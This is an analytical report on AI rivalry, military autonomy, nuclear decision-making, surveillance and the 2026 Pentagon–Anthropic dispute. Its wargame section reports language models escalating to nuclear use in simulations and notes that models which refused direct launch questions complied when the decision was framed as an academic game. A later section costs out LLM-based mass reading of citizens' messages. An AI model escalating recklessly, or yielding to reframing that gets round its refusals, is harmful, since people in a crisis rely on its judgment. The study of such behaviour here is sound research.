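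American spending plans for such systems have grown sharply. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of the money, $54.6 billion, would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $225.9 million the office received the year before.

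Some of the increase is probably existing spending under a new heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's spending on unmanned systems for the first time. The money had also only been requested, and $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion defence budget depended on a special legislative procedure, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Many drones have human pilots, so the $75 billion does not measure spending on autonomous weapons, let alone on AI.

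China publishes much less. Its official defence budget for 2025, about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), has no separate figure for autonomous systems. The government predicted in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and it showed combat drones and uncrewed submarines at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. An American planner can see from this that China is interested in autonomous weapons but not how many it has or how well they work, and this kind of uncertainty makes a security dilemma worse.

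The spending is good evidence that both countries are arming with autonomous systems, but weaker evidence that they are doing so because the other side decides faster. In Ukraine, for example, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so software that can finish the attack after the link fails is useful even against an enemy whose commanders decide slowly.

### Keeping humans in nuclear decisions

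Pressure to decide quickly would be most dangerous if it led a government to let machines launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that most nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this for their countries in November 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI more broadly two years later.

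The two exceptions are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify that a machine would give the order, but a weak country might want one to. If an enemy could kill the country's leaders before they gave an order, an automatic response might be the only way to guarantee retaliation.

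Rendall and colleagues expect this reasoning to appeal to countries that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would give a small crew in a bunker the authority to launch. The Soviet Union considered a version without the crew but did not adopt it, so even a government that badly feared a surprise attack wanted a human to make the final decision.

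A promise of human control also covers only the decision to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If the system had been more convincing, or if he had trusted it more, his presence might have made little difference. An AI system that writes a clear and confident summary for a president with ten minutes to decide could strongly influence the decision without having any authority to launch.

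The promises suggest that rivalry over AI has not yet driven the major powers to automate nuclear launches. But nobody outside these governments can check how they use AI in their warning systems.

### Arming as insurance

A country might also buy weapons in case its rival makes a breakthrough in AI. If it feared for its nuclear deterrent, it could build more missiles, more decoys or new kinds of delivery systems. The rival would see the missiles but couldn't be sure they were only a precaution.

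In Richardson's equations, countries react to the arms their rival has now, but a country that arms as a precaution reacts to the arms it expects its rival to have later. It might therefore start building missiles before the rival has built anything, and an exaggerated forecast could start an arms race that the rival's actual weapons would not have started.

Missile defence has helped prompt weapons build-ups, but there is no clear example of AI doing so yet. American defences helped prompt Russia to develop its Poseidon torpedo, even though they could not have stopped a large Russian attack. By American estimates, China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. Many analysts explain this build-up as a response to American missile defences and precision weapons. It began before language models became a major concern for defence ministries, so fear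 of superintelligence is unlikely to have caused it. But the same fears of American technology could easily extend to AI if Chinese leaders came to believe that a breakthrough was close.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments that automate military advice under pressure will need to know how AI systems behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

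In every turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation represented an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent it was accidental.

The models often used nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When a model used or threatened nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of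 the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If this result is reliable, time pressure could make an AI adviser more dangerous as well as more attractive to a government. But Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused some of the difference.

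The simulation can't show how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. The models were playing a game they could win, often by escalating, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable. The simulation had no comparison group of human players. Twenty-one games are also too few to establish how often a model would act in a particular way, especially when the scenarios differ so much.

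Jensen and colleagues got very different results by asking simpler questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

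GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation with nothing to win, while Payne's models had to respond to an opponent over many turns. Long confrontations may bring out aggression that single questions miss, or the games may reward aggression more than a real crisis would, but these two studies can't establish which.

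The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models in that study refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Payne's models were also playing a game, which is another reason to be careful with his results.

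These studies give governments good reason not to rely on language models for nuclear advice. They do not show that any government intends to rely on them, or that competition over AI would make one do so.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but countries disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, and whether these should be legally binding.

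A group of government experts made some progress in 2026. On 4 September it adopted a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on their legal status. The ICRC considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November, did not agree to start those negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the negotiations. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

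Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC was disappointed and pointed out that 163 countries had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

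China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development. It has also defined the weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that a ban might not affect anything it plans to build.

Countries in an arms race are typically reluctant to give up a weapon that rivals might keep. But this outcome is hard to blame on a race to superintelligence, because Russia, which did the most to obstruct the talks, is not a serious competitor in that race. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones to defend itself, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

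Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without the countries that object. Countries did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller countries from using them but would do little to restrain an arms race between the great powers.

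### How much of this would happen anyway?

Most current arming has older or more immediate causes than the race to superintelligence. When the Pentagon presented its drone budget, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". He had good evidence for this in Ukraine, where cheap drones have destroyed tanks worth thousands of times as much.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains some of the rest. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a programme the Biden administration started in 2023 to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific. American planners worried about China's larger numbers of ships and missiles and about a war over Taiwan, and they would have worried about these even if no one had proposed building a superintelligence.

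In Richardson's model, the effects of an outside cause can easily look like a race. If the war in Ukraine doubled both countries' other pressures to arm from 10 to 20 in the stable case, each country's budget would eventually reach 40 instead of 20, although neither had become more sensitive to the other's weapons. Rising budgets in Washington and Beijing are therefore poor evidence that fear of each other's AI is driving them.

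Autonomous weapons also do not require anything close to superintelligence. A drone that recognises a tank needs only narrow AI, and making that AI better at chess or chemistry would not make the drone much more useful. Stopping the development of superintelligence would leave in place most of today's autonomous weapons and most of the reasons for buying them.

The race probably matters more for cyber operations, because advances in general models lead directly to better hacking. The race may also make governments less willing to accept limits on military AI, since a government that thinks AI will decide the future balance of power has more to lose by agreeing to them. But it is hard to separate this effect from powerful countries' usual reluctance to restrict their own weapons.

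The critics' second premise is therefore more convincing as a warning about the future than as a description of the present. There is little public evidence that either government has bought weapons because it fears its rival will build superintelligence. If leaders began to take that possibility seriously, the security dilemma gives good reason to expect that they would buy more weapons, adding to arsenals that are already growing for other reasons.

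## How rivalry over AI leads to surveillance

When a government can't tell how advanced a rival's AI is, it has reason to spy as well as to arm. Critics of the race to superintelligence expect this surveillance to spread from foreign laboratories to a country's own AI industry, and then to its citizens. Rivalry explains much of the spying on laboratories and the tracking of chips, but much less of the surveillance of whole populations, which governments seem to carry out mainly for domestic reasons.

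### Spying on rival laboratories

Governments spy on foreign AI developers to judge their progress and to steal what they have built. Satellite images don't show what a model can do, so a government usually needs a hacker or a disloyal employee.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

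A company can also copy some of a rival's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, engineers ask one model a huge number of questions and train another on its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This may have been ordinary commercial copying, and Anthropic had an interest in publicising it because the company lobbies for tighter controls on China.

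Spies also cultivate people who run the industry. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

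The public knows much less about American spying on Chinese laboratories, but Chinese officials seem to expect it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would give away secrets.

Espionage of this kind directly affects few people, and it can make a race less dangerous. Spy satellites showed in 1961 that the missile gap was a myth, and good intelligence could likewise expose an imaginary Chinese lead in AI. But someone who can read a laboratory's files can usually copy them too, so a government that fears spies will start to watch its own laboratories.

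### Watching the AI industry at home

If a country's lead in AI depends on files that one employee could copy, its government will want to vet the employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner has called for American laboratories to adopt much stricter vetting and security, and some companies have tightened security on their own. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans, kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection, and limited which staff could discuss sensitive projects.

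Companies also check their customers. Anthropic refuses to sell to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). To enforce such a rule, a company must find out who owns its customers and who is really using an account. The government can require these checks too. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them 18 days later.

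The United States has gone furthest in tracking chips. Smugglers can buy restricted chips through a company in a third country and ship them on to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials were hiding tracking devices in some shipments of servers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring chip features that verify location, and the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would require such features on exported chips.

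A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has extracted its key. In late 2025, Nvidia built software that lets customers check their chips' locations in roughly this way. Lau and colleagues report that after the Megaspeed reports, members of Congress pushed to include stricter export controls in the annual defence bill.

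Chip tracking follows more directly from the rivalry with China than any other kind of surveillance discussed here, since its purpose is to keep hardware away from a competitor. It is also among the least intrusive kinds, because a location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing or for whom. It still alarms China, where it can look like foreign spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied.

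Staff vetting can do more harm to the public, because suspicion tends to spread beyond people with access to secrets. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative looked for Chinese espionage in companies and universities, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. The respondents were not a random sample, so the true figure may be lower, but the fear had reached many people who had never worked on anything secret.

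### The cost of reading everyone's words

Until recently, no government could employ enough people to read everything its citizens wrote. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, for a population of about 16 million. Even so, it could open only some of the post and listen to only some telephone calls.

Suppose a country has 300 million people, and each produces 5,000 words a day in messages, posts and recorded conversations, for a total of 1.5 trillion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take 12.5 million people working every day. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 1.5 trillion English words come to about 2 trillion tokens.

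The table gives the cost of having a language model read the same text, at three list prices from 2025.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | $0.10 | $200,000 | $73 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | $1 | $2 million | $730 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5 | $10 million | $3.65 billion |

Having the cheapest model write a 50-word note on every person each day would add about $8,000 to the daily bill. A secret police force as large as the Stasi relative to the population would need about 1.7 million employees. At $100,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $170 billion a year, more than two thousand times the cost of using the cheapest model. Enough computers for this already exist. In October 2025, Google said it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, more than twenty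 times what this scheme would need.

The comparison flatters the machine, because Stasi employees also recruited informants, searched flats and arrested people. The calculation leaves out three large difficulties.

A government has to obtain people's messages and conversations before it can read them. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and most spoken conversations happen where the police have no microphone they can use. A government can order companies to hand over data, ban encryption or buy records from data brokers, but each takes legal power or money. In a country with independent courts, access to data would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost of reading it.

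Second, the model will make mistakes. Suppose 3,000 of the 300 million people are planning an attack. A model that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag about 2,970 plotters and 300,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. These errors might hardly matter to a government that wants to frighten its critics into silence. They could even help it, because people would know that one careless remark might bring the police to their door.

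Third, someone has to act on what the model finds. If the government ran this search once a month and an investigator spent one day on each flag, it would need about 15,000 investigators. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance still depends heavily on people, including informants who make up around one percent of the population. AI reduces the work of noticing dissent much more than the work of visiting dissidents, although a government could automate some punishments, such as blocking a person's bank account or train tickets.

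### Why governments watch their own citizens

Mass surveillance is easier when reading what people write costs little, but a government still needs a reason to do it. The best evidence on those reasons comes from China, where the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have studied government purchases of facial recognition.

*AI-tocracy* (2023) combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local police bought significantly more facial recognition software in the next quarter, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

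The weather comparison matters because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places would be misleading. The evidence is still indirect, because places that bought more facial recognition may also have hired more officers or become better at preventing protests in other ways.

The companies that won these contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years than they had before, including products for commercial customers. In a separate study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies developed more commercial software when their police contracts gave them access to more surveillance data. Surveillance might therefore make a country's AI industry more competitive, which would give a government in a race another reason to allow it. The advantage is probably largest in fields such as facial recognition, where police have data that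 nobody else has, and surveillance footage is unlikely to help much with models that write code.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. The study found no such pattern in American AI exports or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. Democratic institutions tended to weaken in the importing countries around the same time, but the study can't establish whether the technology weakened them or whether governments that were already becoming more repressive chose to buy it.

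Later reports describe a move from monitoring faces to monitoring text. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. Two months later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing language models to monitor writing in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Police forces probably have few officers who can read these languages, so AI would save the most labour there.

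This evidence suggests that domestic control is the main motive. Officials in Chinese cities bought cameras after local protests, and they would have had the same reason to buy them if the United States had no AI industry. But the studies compare places within China, or countries with one another, and rivalry with the United States affects every Chinese city at once. If that rivalry led Beijing to spend more on surveillance across the country, a comparison between cities would not detect the increase.

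American examples also have mostly domestic motives. Two programmes from 2025, for example, had little to do with Chinese AI. In March, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. In April, the immigration service agreed to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, about $30 million for software to help it find and track people it wanted to deport.

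The Cold War is better evidence for the critics' view. Under the SHAMROCK programme, American telegraph companies gave intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams from 1945, and by the 1970s analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month. The FBI began COINTELPRO in 1956 against the Communist Party and later used similar methods against civil rights leaders. Fear of a foreign rival helped justify watching Americans who had no connection to that rival. The rivalry was ideological as well as technological, and the FBI was looking for people who sympathised with the enemy. A race to build superintelligence might produce fewer such suspects, unless governments begin to treat opponents of the race as agents of the other side.

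### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and one of the country's leading AI companies clashed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute tests whether a private company can limit what its government does with AI.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*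 (2026).

Anthropic objected to the word "lawful" because American law permits a great deal of surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In his February statement, Amodei argued that AI can automatically assemble these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

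The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how the country fights. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles doesn't have time to do that. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier who can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. This argument is strong for battlefield weapons but weaker for domestic surveillance, where decisions are rarely so urgent and the main worry is that existing law permits too much.

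Both sides sometimes exaggerated how much control Anthropic had. Its limits were only written terms. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the rules on surveillance, it might never have been caught. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

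On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

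Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. Critics called its terms vague, and on 2 March the company added a clause that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says the Pentagon assured the company that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled explanations raised further doubts about what it would do for the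 government. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons from its Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it had punished Anthropic for keeping. The exact terms may differ in important ways, but the similarity suggests that the dispute was at least partly about who would interpret the limits and about Anthropic's public criticism.

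Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws send challenges to different places. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
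| Why the government acted, according to the court | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The court noted that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. It permanently blocked the designation.

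The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, citing the "active military conflict" the United States was then in, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court had found similar evidence much less persuasive. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude,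 and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards and could make the government lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

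For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By May, Google, xAI and six other companies had already agreed to provide AI for its classified systems, Harris and Cho report.

The case is mixed evidence that rivalry leads to surveillance. Nothing in the court record shows that the Pentagon was using Claude to watch Americans on a large scale or planned to. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban. But in January Hegseth had issued a strategy memorandum ordering the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. In it, he described military AI as a race and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. Rivalry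 was therefore part of the official justification for removing the limits, even if anger at Anthropic explains why the punishment was so severe.

### The case for winning

Many people who fear AI surveillance conclude that democracies have to win the race, including Amodei, who defied the Pentagon over surveillance. He opens his statement by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries.

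China's police have used facial recognition and phone searches to control Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and its companies sell similar technology abroad. Aschenbrenner expects a dictator with superintelligence to do far worse. AI systems loyal to the regime could check every citizen for signs of dissent, and robot police and soldiers would never refuse an order or change sides. Dictators have always needed the cooperation of thousands of people who might turn against them, and superintelligence could remove that need.

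If such a government also gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could impose this system on other countries. Even a much smaller lead would let it set technical standards and supply cheap surveillance to any ruler who wanted it. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and Andrew Imbrie argued in *The New Fire* (2022) that autocracies will use AI for their own ends unless democracies shape the technology first. If so, a democracy that slowed down to protect its citizens' privacy might lose the race and fail to protect that privacy.

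The export studies support part of this argument. Autocracies and weak democracies turn to China for surveillance technology, especially when they face unrest. But the studies don't show that an American lead in superintelligence would stop the trade. Facial recognition is narrow AI that many companies can already build, and American companies sell it too. An Associated Press investigation found in 2025 that American technology companies had for years supplied equipment that Chinese police used for surveillance. An American lead would do little to stop sales of existing surveillance technology, although it could prevent the much worse outcome that Aschenbrenner describes.

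Critics reply that racing weakens the institutions that are supposed to make a democratic victory safer. A government in a race has reason to keep its projects secret, which makes them harder for courts and journalists to examine. It can also claim that limits on its power help the enemy. When several companies compete for its contracts, it can replace one that insists on limits. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Each company may prefer that all of them refuse to help with mass surveillance, but a company that refuses alone may lose the contract without preventing the surveillance.

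The Anthropic dispute supports this reply, but it also shows that American checks still have some force. Anthropic could criticise the president, sue the government and win in one court. OpenAI tightened its contract after a public outcry. A Chinese company that publicly defied the military could expect no such protection. These protections are a good reason to prefer that the United States lead, if someone must, but the country would have to preserve them while racing. Amodei seems to recognise this. In an essay that the California court quotes, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

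A company's contract is a poor way to set such a limit, because the next supplier may not insist on it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this point in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* and blames Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to the whims of private companies.

Congress could limit domestic surveillance without slowing AI development much. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. American developers don't need the government to buy its citizens' location records in order to build better models than China's. Banning such purchases would protect Americans from their own government whether or not their country won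 the race.

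## What would make weapons races and surveillance permanent

Critics of the race to superintelligence fear that weapons and surveillance systems built hastily during the race will outlast the rivalry, and that eventually nobody will be able to remove them. Governments have reversed several arms build-ups and spying programmes, but under conditions that advanced AI might weaken. For example, a law against buying personal data would protect Americans only while courts could enforce it and agencies obeyed their rulings.

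### What lock-in means

For weapons and surveillance, the definition of lock-in given earlier is more useful than two others. It counts something as locked in if it lasts for a very long time because those who would change it cannot. One definition quoted in *What is lock-in?* counts any property of the world that will very probably last for a very long time, which would include the saltiness of the sea. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a much narrower definition, in which a single authority with AGI makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change.

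Many things last without being locked in. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, mostly out of habit. A government may finish a useless warplane because it has already spent $20 billion on it, but it could still cancel the plane tomorrow. Some outdated laws last for decades because legislatures are slow. A programme is locked in if it would survive even if most citizens and their representatives wanted to end it and kept trying for 50 years. The floppy disks, the warplane and probably the outdated laws would not survive that.

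Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admits in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of this is "pretty hand-wavy". A surveillance state that lasted a century is much easier to imagine, and would still be bad.

### The danger of stopping first

Fear can keep a weapons race going even after everyone regrets it. In a trust dilemma, both countries would gain by stopping together, but neither wants to stop first.

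Disarmament also gets harder as arsenals shrink. Suppose two countries agree to keep 5,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly keeps 50 more. Its 1 percent advantage hardly matters. If they agree to keep none, the same 50 warheads give it a monopoly. Two governments that trust each other enough to agree to deep cuts might therefore still not agree to abolition.

A similar fear discourages leaders from ending surveillance at home. If a president ends a spying programme and terrorists then attack, many voters will blame the president, whether or not the programme would have prevented the attack. A president who keeps the programme faces few consequences for abuses the public never hears about.

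### Agencies and suppliers

People also come to depend on a programme. At $10 billion a year, it costs America's roughly 130 million households about $77 each, which few of them will notice. A company that receives $1 billion of the money can afford to spend millions lobbying for the programme. Legislators who want to know whether it works must usually ask the agency that runs it, whose staff may lose their jobs if the answer is no.

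President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the influence of the military-industrial complex. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says it formed partly because the success of the Manhattan Project encouraged government and business to spend heavily on sciences with military potential. Jedlička sees today's network of technology companies, investors and defence agencies as its successor. Such interests can bring a programme back after a government has ended it. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but President Reagan revived it four years later and the Air Force bought 100.

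AI companies may depend less on military programmes than aircraft manufacturers do, because they have many other customers. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work rather than drop two restrictions, which a shipyard that builds only warships could hardly have done.

### Arms races that governments reversed

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build expensive battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets of large warships, scrap many ships and build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals would have had time to respond if a country cheated. Navies then competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired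 at the end of 1936.

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk even more, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of Soviet military spending, and his 1987 treaty with Reagan let each country's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Withdrawing first was fairly safe because the United States still had thousands of long-range weapons.

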